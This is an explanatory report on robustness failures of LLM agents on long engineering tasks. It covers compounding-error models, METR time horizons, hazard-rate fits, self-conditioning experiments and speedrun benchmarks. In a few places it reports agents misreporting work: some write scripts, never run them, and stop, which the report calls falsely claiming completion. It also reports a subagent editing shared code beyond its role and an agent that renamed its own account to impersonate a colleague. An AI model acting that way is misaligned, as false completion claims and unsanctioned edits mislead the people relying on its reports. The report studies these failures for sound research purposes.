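# Why good ideas often break under execution: robustness failures of LLM agents on long engineering tasks

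## What a long engineering task asks of an agent

An LLM agent is a large language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Companies and researchers now give these agents engineering tasks that take hours or days, such as repairing a software repository or repeating a published training run. An agent can choose a sound method and still deliver nothing usable because something goes wrong during execution. Execution here means the coding, running, debugging, measuring and checking needed to get from a chosen method to a result that tests it fairly. This report covers accidental failures, not those caused by an attacker.

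In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an experiment from August 2026, agents tried to make a small language model train in fewer steps. Grok 4.5, a model from xAI, tried row normalization, which rescales each row of a weight update to a common size. Twice, its code contained a scaling bug, the result looked bad, and the agent dropped the change. The bug makes it unclear whether row normalization was a bad idea for that program or the agent never really tested it.

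A score alone can't show why an attempt failed. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a flat learning curve or a crash can come from a weak hypothesis, an evaluation that measures the wrong thing, or a defect in the code. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide to research with agents, gives the example of an agent whose program ran out of memory and who concluded that its method "doesn't scale". The real cause was a large matrix that the program didn't need to build. Once that matrix was replaced, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider problem that research agents judge ideas by program scores, which vary with the program used to implement the idea.

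Some failures, however, have causes other than bad execution. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) classifies the failed runs of a small Gemini model on two benchmarks of scientific discovery. On one, the most common error was a claim that the agent's own data did not support, which is a failure of measurement and checking. On the other, a chemistry benchmark, the agent most often searched too narrow a range of hypotheses, which better code would not have fixed.

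### The loop, the harness and the state outside the model

A language model only takes in and produces text, so to act it needs software around it, called the harness (or scaffold in some papers). At each step, the harness gives the model the instruction, the history so far and a description of the available tools. The model writes some reasoning and one action, such as a shell command or a file edit. The harness carries out the action and adds the output to the history, and the next step begins. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces this cycle of thought, action and observation to ReAct, a 2023 design, and finds it still dominant.

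Prime Intellect's set-up shows how much the harness determines about an agent's work. Each agent received a repository, a rulebook and one message telling it never to stop or ask for input. It worked on an eight-GPU machine, in a sandbox whose only internet access was the connection to its own model. To claim a record, it had to run its training program eight times, and a script it could not edit then accepted or rejected the claim.

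*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the harness, not the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete. It lists measuring how much each contributes to an agent's ability on long tasks as an open problem, and a single comparison may not settle it. Prime Intellect ran the model Kimi K3 in two harnesses, and the best runs ended 44 training steps apart. But two runs of one model in the same harness could differ by about 54 training steps after a day, so the gap between harnesses may be due to chance.

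At each step, the model can use only what is in its context, which has a fixed maximum size. A run of several days produces far more text than fits, so the harness drops or summarizes older material, and any detail left out is lost unless the agent wrote it down somewhere. Performance can fall well before the context is full. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which web agents succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when a long interaction history surrounded the same tasks, even though the information they needed was still in the context. Those models are now old, so the drop may be a different size in current ones.

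The work exists outside the model, in files, installed packages, running jobs and the variables of an open programming session. The model's context holds only a description of these things, which can become outdated. One of Prime Intellect's agents started several subagents to advise it, and later noticed that its training code had changed unexpectedly. It guessed that a subagent had edited the shared folder, and in later requests it told subagents to analyse only and edit nothing. Kimi K3, working in a persistent Python session, guarded against a similar problem by writing a function that restored the clean training program after every trial.

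### One small task from instruction to final check

Take an invented but ordinary assignment: train the small model in this repository with its published settings, and confirm that it reaches the reported validation loss of 3.28. (Validation loss measures prediction error on text that the model did not train on; lower is better.)

The agent begins by reading the instructions and installing packages. It can misuse tools at this stage, and Albayaydh and colleagues list the usual forms, including wrong argument values, invented function names and needless repeat calls. Most such errors make the command fail with an error message, so the agent can fix them in the next step. A command that runs without error but does the wrong thing is more dangerous. For example, an installer may put the packages into a different copy of Python from the one the training program uses.

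Next the agent downloads the training data. If the connection drops halfway, the agent may see a file with the right name and assume it has the whole set. Nothing then forces it to check this false belief about its environment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an extreme case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Evidence of the mix-up had appeared on its screen twice.

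With half the data, training goes poorly. The agent raises the learning rate, then lengthens the run, and both changes would be reasonable if the data were complete. These later mistakes form a cascade because an earlier one caused them, rather than each arising independently. Wang and colleagues borrow three useful terms from the engineering of dependable computers. The fault is the candidate cause (accepting the partial file), the error is the resulting deviation in the state of the work (a truncated data set), and the failure, which can come hours after the fault, is the breach of what the user asked for.

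Then the repository's custom optimizer, the routine that updates the model's weights, fails to compile. The agent swaps in a standard one to keep going and never swaps it back, which quietly changes the experiment. This is an example of implementation drift, in which a simpler or more familiar method replaces the intended one when the work gets hard. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) sorts failures by the stage of research in which they appear, but puts drift from the goal and errors that spread in a separate group because neither belongs to one stage.

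When training ends at 3.30, the agent may misread the result even if the measurement is sound. Training results vary with the random starting point, which researchers call seed noise, so a single run slightly above or below the target neither disproves nor confirms the published figure. Prime Intellect accepted that a program had reached 3.28 only if it averaged below 3.27859 over eight runs. With that margin, a program that had not reached 3.28 would pass by luck about one time in a thousand. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, has a category for agents that run the correct experiment but draw the wrong conclusion.

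The agent's last step is to report its work, and it can falsely claim completion without inventing any numbers. *FIRE-Bench* also records agents that write all the scripts, never run them, and stop. A final check that looks for a finished log file would catch this. A check that only compares the loss with 3.28 would still pass a run that reached that loss with half the data and the wrong optimizer.

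### What makes a task long

That example had few steps, yet a mistake in an early one could ruin everything after it. Wang and colleagues base their definition on this dependence, calling a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from errors across repeated interactions. Chen and colleagues define the horizon more simply, as the number of sequential decisions the task needs, and distinguish it from the size of the model's context and from any memory that lasts between sessions. A harness can use summaries to fit a long task into a small context, and a model with a huge context may never be given a long task.

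No single step threshold would work for every kind of task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) notes that agents controlling a body can fail abruptly after a few actions, while web agents handle similar numbers of steps. Step counts also depend on both the difficulty of the task and the agent's mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long record may show only that the agent struggled.

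Clock time differs from both the number of steps and the time a skilled person would need. Running an overnight training job takes one step, ten hours of clock time and perhaps five minutes of a skilled person's work. Tracking down a subtle bug might take a person two days and an agent forty minutes. The agent that waited for Alex Turner took 98 actions in 22 minutes, and only two of them changed anything outside the agent.

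Human working time is the basis of the best-known measure, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the figures. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that duration. In a simple form,

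p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h the 50% time horizon and β the steepness of the decline. At t = h the chance is one half. If β were 1, the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time would be a quarter of h. A 50% horizon of one week therefore does not mean that an agent can work unattended for a week. It means that the agent fails about half of the tasks that would take an expert a week, however long its own attempts last.

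### Once, every time, and under changed conditions

Capability here means that an agent can do a task at least once. Reliability means that it does the task every time. Robustness means that it still does the task when conditions change but the task remains solvable, for example when a tool is renamed or a package is updated.

Two similar-looking measures separate the first pair. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For an agent with a 70% chance on each independent attempt:

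- pass@3 = 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%
- pass^3 = 0.7³ = 34.3%

The same agent looks nearly perfect if somebody can pick out the good attempt afterwards, and poor if every attempt must succeed. An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest also averages 70%, but its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 70%. Retrying doesn't help this agent, although it helps the first one a great deal. Neither pass@k nor pass^k measures robustness, since all k attempts take place under the same conditions.

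### How capable agents were in late 2026

These failures occur in highly capable systems. In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays figures from The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and METR's tests have included few very long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January suite took eight hours or more (METR, 2026), though the November update added much longer ones. In Prime Intellect's experiment, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worked for under nine days without internet access and cut the training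 run from 3,290 steps to 2,726, about 82% of the way to the human record of 2,600.

Agents do less well on work that no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam uses internal OpenAI and Google data to argue that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. Firms' own data are hard for outsiders to assess, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

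### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical models show what a given error rate per step implies over hundreds of steps. Their results are exact only for agents that satisfy the models' assumptions, and real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes.

Controlled experiments come closest to answering the question about row normalization. An experimenter can hold an idea fixed and have several programs implement it, or hold a task fixed and change one tool. However, the tasks in these experiments are usually short or artificial. Annotated records of failed runs show where actual work went wrong, but the annotator already knows how each run ended, and a collection of only failures cannot show how often successful runs contain the same mistakes.

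Whole research projects and long software projects provide the most realistic evidence, but it is also the hardest to interpret. They are expensive, so there are few of them, and both the idea and its execution change from run to run, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure. Testing a fix can help identify the cause. If adding a check on results raises the success rate without changing the model or its ideas, or giving the agent more attempts or computing time, then missing checks caused some of the earlier failures.

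## How errors add up over many steps: models and a controlled test

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that one result tells nothing about the next, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. A run of n steps then succeeds only if all n steps go right, which happens with probability

p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

With 99% accuracy per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of the time. For the same run to succeed 90% of the time, p has to be 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9%. Solving for n gives the length H at which the chance of success has dropped to a chosen level s:

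H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that single-step tests hide progress. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a short test, but it multiplies the run length that has a 50% chance of success by ten. In a 2023 talk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to make a more pessimistic argument, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

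Both arguments assume that the agent never repairs its mistakes, but over a long run, repairing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. An agent that errs on 5% of its steps and never fixes its mistakes gets through 100 steps only 0.6% of the time. If it caught and fully undid four out of five mistakes, only 1% of its steps would do lasting damage, and it would succeed 37% of the time, as often as an agent with 99% accuracy that repairs nothing.

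### The half-life of an agent

Steps are awkward to compare across tasks, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced them with the time a skilled person would need. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that human time, its success rate decays like a radioactive isotope:

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which equals METR's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

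Ord reasons that a long task consists of many smaller ones and the agent must succeed at all of them. The model allows unequal subtasks, as long as an hour of work carries the same total risk whether it is one piece or six ten-minute pieces. Ord drew these curves over METR's published results by eye and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, but called the result suggestive and asked for a formal test.

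Comparing an agent's 50% and 80% time horizons tests whether its failure rate is constant. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), so a constant failure rate implies an 80% horizon 0.322 times as long as the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The predicted 80% horizon is therefore 19 minutes, close to the reported 15. The fit is much worse for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR reported only 27 in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*.

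Part of that mismatch could be noise. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon, quoted in *How to game the METR plot*, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the bottom of that interval, the predicted 80% horizon would be 35 minutes, not far from 27 minutes. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The larger January suite has more, but METR had measured how long people take for just five of them and estimated the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

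The 27-minute 80% horizon also comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, as a reply to Jonas Moss's post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* confirms. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the curve's steepness β, with the 80% horizon equal to 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.093 corresponds to a β of about 0.58, a very gentle slope. A few unexpected failures on short tasks, or successes on long ones, would flatten the curve and widen the gap between the two horizons. The fitting procedure also affects the results. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a mistake in the regularization (a penalty that restrains the fitted curve) lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Even the full 20% would only lower the prediction from 93 minutes to 74.

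Other models deviate in the same direction, so noise in one model's results can't be the whole explanation. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons. A constant failure rate would make them only 3.1 times as long.

Hamilton (2026) took this as a sign that agents become less likely to fail the longer they have survived. He refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

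S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^κ),

in which c sets the time scale and κ sets the direction. The failure rate, or hazard, is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Every model came out below 1, with the best ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans came out at about 0.37. Hamilton's reading is that a person who gets through the first few minutes of a task rarely fails later. In February 2026 this persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to withdraw the constant-rate hypothesis, although he was still puzzled by Opus 4.5. He had reason to be, since a κ of 0.6 would put its 80% horizon at about 44 minutes.

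However, the Weibull and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, and each fit better for seven models. They differ where there is little data. Ord calculates that the 99% horizon is twenty times shorter under the Weibull curve than under METR's. Anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99 times out of 100 therefore can't get a dependable task length from these fits.

A mix of easy and hard tasks can also make the failure rate appear to fall over time, even if the agent becomes no less likely to fail during any given run. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate on every task, but half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Its average success rate falls to 80% at about 40 minutes and to 50% at about 3 hours. The ratio of those times is 0.22, whereas a single constant failure rate would give 0.32. Hard tasks account for most of the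 failures at short lengths. At longer lengths, the successes come mainly from easy tasks, so the average declines slowly.

Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) shows that any curve of METR's form with a β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate but differ in difficulty. It could equally come from tasks on which the failure rate rises during the run. Opus 4.5 has a β of 0.58, so the gap between its 50% and 80% time horizons can't show how its failure rate changes within a run.

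Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If the failure rate is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, so both short runs should succeed as often as the long one does. They should do so more often if the rate rises during a run, and less often if it falls. Zhao made this comparison using METR's public records of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the original suite, the results pointed to a rising rate.

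That second result is fragile. In the newer suite, it disappeared when the analysis kept only tasks with measured human times. It also depends on assuming that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed and that difficulty varies equally at every task length, and the data can't confirm either assumption. A "rising rate" might only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Separating these explanations would require running the same task at several lengths, which METR's suite doesn't do.

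For now, the half-life is a useful rule of thumb for success rates near 50%. It is too optimistic for an agent that has to be reliable, and even a good fit to the data would not show that the agent fails by accumulating independent errors.

### When one mistake makes the next more likely

Measuring a task by how long it takes a human doesn't show what happens from one step to the next. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses records in which every step of a run is labeled correct or incorrect. These labels show directly that errors are far from independent across steps. In software engineering, an agent's step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step but 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, which here means tasks in an interactive terminal, the rates are 5.3% and 58.1%.

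These four numbers are enough for a simple model with two states. After a correct step the agent is in a good state and errs rarely. After a wrong step it is in a bad state and errs often. Let w be the share of steps that are wrong in the long run. A wrong step follows either a correct step or another wrong one, so in software engineering

w = 0.030 × (1 − w) + 0.404 × w,

which gives w = 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.596) ≈ 4.8%.

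In a run with no mistakes, every step after the first follows a correct one, so the 3.0% error rate applies to each. If the first step has the same error rate, a 28-step run, the average length in the software data, has a 0.97^28 ≈ 43% chance of containing no mistakes. If errors occurred independently at the overall rate of 4.8%, that chance would be 0.952^28 ≈ 25%.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
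| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of error after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of error after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Long-run share of wrong steps | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Average steps per run | 28 | 33 |
| Clean runs in the two-state model | 43% | 17% |
| Clean runs if errors were independent | 25% | 2% |

The difference arises because errors cluster. Wrong steps come in streaks that average 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use, so the same number of errors spoils fewer runs. Calculating pⁿ from an agent's average error rate would underestimate how often long runs succeed, especially where errors cluster most.

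Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if it solves the task despite its first mistake. Among runs with a first mistake, 72% of software runs recovered, but only 19% of computer-use runs did. A clean run does not necessarily succeed, but if every one did, the two-state model would predict success in 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.72 ≈ 84% of software runs, about twice the share of clean ones, and in about 32% of computer-use runs. These figures only illustrate the effect of recovery, because the collection was not a random sample of agent work and many of its failed runs went wrong gradually, without one identifiable first mistake.

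A correct step after a wrong one also doesn't mean that the agent has recovered, because the model includes only the quality of each decision, not the lasting damage from earlier ones. The agent in the earlier example, which accepted a half-downloaded data set, could go on to write flawless code for twenty steps. Each step would count as correct, but the experiment would still be spoiled.

Unequal task difficulty could produce the jump from 3.0% to 40.4% even if one mistake has no effect on the next, just as it can produce a falling failure rate. Suppose the agent errs on half of all steps in the hardest 8% of runs and on 1% of steps in the other 92%, and that errors within each run are independent. Pooling all the steps gives an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 41% after a wrong one, almost exactly the observed rates. The rate is higher after a wrong step because most wrong steps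 come from the hard runs.

This alternative predicts that 69% of 28-step runs will be clean, instead of 43%, so the share of clean runs could in principle distinguish the two explanations. Both probably contribute, since some tasks are certainly harder than others and some mistakes certainly cause later ones. Separating their effects requires an experiment that keeps the task fixed and changes only the earlier mistakes.

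### Giving the model the plan and testing only execution

Sinha and colleagues ran such an experiment, in which the model did not have to choose a method. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. If the total was 12 and the next word stood for −30, the right answer was −18. Because the model was given both the knowledge it needed (the dictionary) and the plan (the list of words), any failure was one of execution.

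Two scores separate inherited errors from new ones. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy measures whether the model updated its own previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. If a model makes one mistake and then adds correctly for the rest of the run, the run counts as a failure for task accuracy from then on, but turn accuracy recovers on the next turn.

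The first trials used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which ranged in size from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each turn involved one word, and the models did no written reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far above the error rate on the first turn.

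Within each family, larger models kept a correct total for many more turns than smaller ones, although their accuracy on the first turn was nearly the same. Every model was given the whole dictionary, so the larger models' advantage came from repeating an easy operation more reliably, not from knowing more.

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, which pⁿ doesn't allow for. A longer conversation might be harder to process whatever it contains, or the model might do worse because it sees its own earlier mistakes. To separate these two plausible causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy drops even with an entirely correct history, length is the cause. Any further drop as the fraction of wrong answers grows must come from the mistakes, because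 the length and the task stay the same.

Both effects appeared. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, and each increase in the injected error rate lowered it further. The paper calls this second effect self-conditioning. It directly demonstrates a cascade in which an earlier mistake leaves a wrong number behind and also makes the model worse at the next sum.

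Larger models overcame only the effect of length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they still deteriorated when it contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models are trained to predict the likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains good examples to imitate.

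Letting models reason before they answer made the largest difference, but the effect depended on how they had learned to reason. Prompting ordinary models to write out their working did not remove self-conditioning, but the Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to think first were as accurate at turn 100 when all previous answers were wrong as when all were right. The training may have shifted them from continuing the text towards getting the task right. It may also have helped that their earlier reasoning was removed from the history between turns and that their new reasoning did not refer back to previous answers.

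Two cheaper fixes had mixed results:

- Asking the model to recheck its previous total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the extra text filled their context sooner and they then collapsed faster. The Qwen3 thinking models barely benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the recheck itself.
- Keeping only the most recent turns in the context let Gemma3-12B last considerably longer. It works here because the latest total is all the model needs from the past.

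A further test measured the most words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest ordinary models failed beyond about six. Among thinking models, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the pⁿ model, GPT-5's result implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet's about one in 1,900. A model could in theory add up a list in parallel, so the researchers repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which need to be done in sequence, and found a similar pattern.

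Those error rates are far below the 3.0% that Rahman and colleagues found for steps that follow a correct step in software work. The models and the definition of a step differ, but a gap of up to 300-fold suggests that most mistakes in engineering don't come from an inability to repeat a known operation. Many of those mistakes must come from choosing the next action and working out what state the files and programs are in, both of which the running-sum task removes by design.

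The evidence for self-conditioning in realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures on three agent benchmarks for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistance), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). Nobody altered the history in those runs, so an agent may have repeated a mistake because it was in the history or because the agent couldn't find a better action.

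There are other reasons to be careful about applying the result to engineering agents. The summing task has one correct plan, and its score gives no credit for a repaired mistake. The models date from 2025, and the finding that thinking removes self-conditioning comes from a single model family, since GPT-5 and its rivals were tested only on the single-turn task. Newer agents usually reason before they act, so they may be affected much less by seeing their own errors, although reasoning would not restore a deleted file or complete a data set.

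### More steps or more text

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) revisits several of these questions with different tasks. In three of them, the model processes a stream of operations to keep several account balances, follow one variable through a series of assignments, or apply edits to a short string in order. In the fourth, which is closer to agent work, the model must follow a hidden chain of nodes by calling a tool that reveals only the next link, so it can't plan the route in advance. A simulator checks every answer exactly. The nine models range from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3 and include three commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. All were well behind the frontier by the time the study appeared.

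Mittal fitted three decline curves to the results for each combination of model and task. The pⁿ curve fitted best in 28 of 36 cases. In the others, success stayed near perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply. Mittal concludes that collapse on long enough tasks is a mathematical certainty, but that follows only if the agent never recovers from errors.

Results on the tool task fit pⁿ rather poorly. If pⁿ held, doubling the number of steps would square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B solved every chain of two or four steps and 87% of those with eight, which implies about 76% at sixteen, but its actual rate was 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% at eight steps to zero at sixteen, where pⁿ predicts 45%. A test that stopped at eight steps would have shown little sign of either drop. The samples look small, though. Every published rate on this task is a multiple of one fifteenth, which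 suggests fifteen runs per cell, and Qwen2.5-7B did better at sixteen steps than at four.

Accuracy also fell within runs, from 58% of steps in the first third to 44% in the last. Every run contributes to both thirds, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks can't produce this drop by itself. The drop agrees with Sinha and colleagues' finding that errors become more frequent as a run goes on. It isn't a full replication, because Mittal did not inject errors, and some of the later mistakes may come from an earlier wrong balance carried forward rather than new errors. Mittal also found that in 21% of runs, and more often in longer ones, the harness could not read some of the model's output as a valid action. A run can therefore fail because of unreadable output even when the model's reasoning is sound.

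The study's projections of success by task length are best ignored. Mittal takes the average accuracy per step, 61%, and projects 42% success on tasks of eight steps and 24% on tasks of a hundred. But 61% accuracy compounds to about 2% over eight steps (0.61^8) and practically zero over a hundred. Averaging separate curves for strong and weak models could give a slow decline like the one reported, but Mittal describes the projection as coming from the mean accuracy.

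The study compares three ways of presenting the same operations. In the natural version, the model receives one operation per turn and sees the whole history. A compressed version keeps the same turns but shortens the history to a recent window plus a carried-over state. A third version puts all the operations into a single turn. With compression, each doubling of task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69, compared with 0.44 in the natural version. This suggests that long context was not the main problem, since shortening the history would then have been expected to help. Putting everything into one turn lowered success overall but left the rate of decline about the same as in the natural version, at 0.40.

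Mittal infers that the decline is caused by the number of dependent steps and not by the length of the context. That goes further than the comparison allows, because compression changes what information the model has as well as how much it has to read. The inference also seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who found that a short window helped, though the difference may be due to the tasks. In the running sum, one number contains everything worth keeping, so cutting old turns mainly removes bad examples. A model tracking several balances may need its earlier working, and Mittal suggests that losing it did the harm. If the carried-over state is already wrong, a model with a shortened history may also have nothing to check it against.

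## Experiments that separate the idea from its execution

Sinha and colleagues could blame every failure on execution because they gave the model a correct plan. In engineering research, nobody knows beforehand whether the plan is right. A bad result refutes an idea, at least for the program at hand, only if the code does what the idea requires and enough runs rule out bad luck.

In one of Prime Intellect's runs, the agent, Kimi K3, replaced the usual optimizer with SOAP, which converts each gradient to a new coordinate system before computing the update. The loss was 4.79, against about 3.31 for the usual optimizer. The agent then tested SOAP on a toy problem, where it still had 79% of its starting error after 400 steps, while the simplest standard method had less than 1%. The code had been carrying a running average of squared gradients from one coordinate system to the next as if it were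 an ordinary set of gradients. Once the agent reset that average at each change of coordinates, the loss in full training fell to 3.57. Only this second result is fair evidence against SOAP in that program, because the first mainly reflected the bug, and poor settings or another bug could still explain part of the remaining gap.

Another Kimi K3 run is harder to judge. The agent tuned the coefficients of a routine that evens out the components of each weight update. The tuned routine was nearly perfect in simulation, but training ended at a loss of 3.28895, against 3.28684 with the standard coefficients. Prime Intellect treats this as a rejection, but its own record rule suggests more caution. Under that rule, a program whose true loss is 3.28 has about one chance in a thousand of averaging 0.00141 lower over eight runs. This implies a seed noise σ, the standard deviation from one run to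 the next, of about

σ = 0.00141 × √8 / 3.09 ≈ 0.0013.

If both losses came from single runs, a gap this large in the wrong direction would appear about one time in eight even if the new coefficients made no difference.

### What extra runs can and cannot fix

Noise and bugs both hide good ideas, but only noise shrinks with more runs. Suppose a change truly lowers the loss by half the seed noise, and the agent trains n times with the change and n times without it. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), so the change looks better with probability

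Φ(0.5 × √(n/2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose that 30% of the agent's implementations contain a bug that always makes the change look worse. Only the other 70% can give the right answer, so each probability shrinks by that factor.

| Runs with and without the change | Looks better if the code is always correct | Looks better if 30% of implementations are faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
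| 1 each | 64% | 45% |
| 3 each | 73% | 51% |
| 8 each | 84% | 59% |

Even with unlimited runs, the last column could not exceed 70%, because each repeat runs the same faulty code. Halving the share of faulty implementations to 15% would give 62% with three runs each, which is higher than the result of eight runs each at the original share.

Extra runs also increase the share of bad results that come from bugs. Bugs account for 54% of the cases in which this good idea looks bad with one run each, and 73% with eight runs each. An agent that runs many seeds without checking its code therefore becomes more confident in a verdict that its own bugs probably caused. The numbers are invented, and some real bugs make a change look better, but the calculation shows why repetition alone can't distinguish a bad idea from bad execution. An experiment also needs independent evidence that the idea works,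 or several executors for the same idea.

### Giving agents a method that works

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is built from improvements that people had already made to work. The improvements come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small GPT-2 model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight H100 GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut that time from 45 minutes to under three. In each of the benchmark's 19 tasks, an agent receives the training script behind one record and has to match the speed of the next.

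The agent gets either no hint or some combination of three: pseudocode for the change, a description in ordinary prose, and a short text written like a research paper. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

recovered share = (old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time).

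If the old record took ten minutes, the new one took eight, and the agent's program takes nine, the agent has recovered 50% of the speedup. Returning the original script unchanged scores zero.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models with five search procedures, which differ in how the agent chooses an earlier attempt to improve or debug. They repeated every combination three times, allowing 20 attempts per run. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. The table shows the results with hints, as ranges across the five search procedures.

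| Model | Pseudocode | Prose description | Short paper | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 40–43% | 16–26% | 12–25% | 24–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7–20% | 6–10% | 9–20% | 24–41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13–23% | 9–19% | 15–24% | 14–26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5–18% | 3–14% | 6–34% | 10–31% |

Even the best combination recovered less than half of an improvement known to work. The researchers reran the human scripts on their own machines and got almost exactly the published times, so neither the ideas nor the hardware can explain the shortfall.

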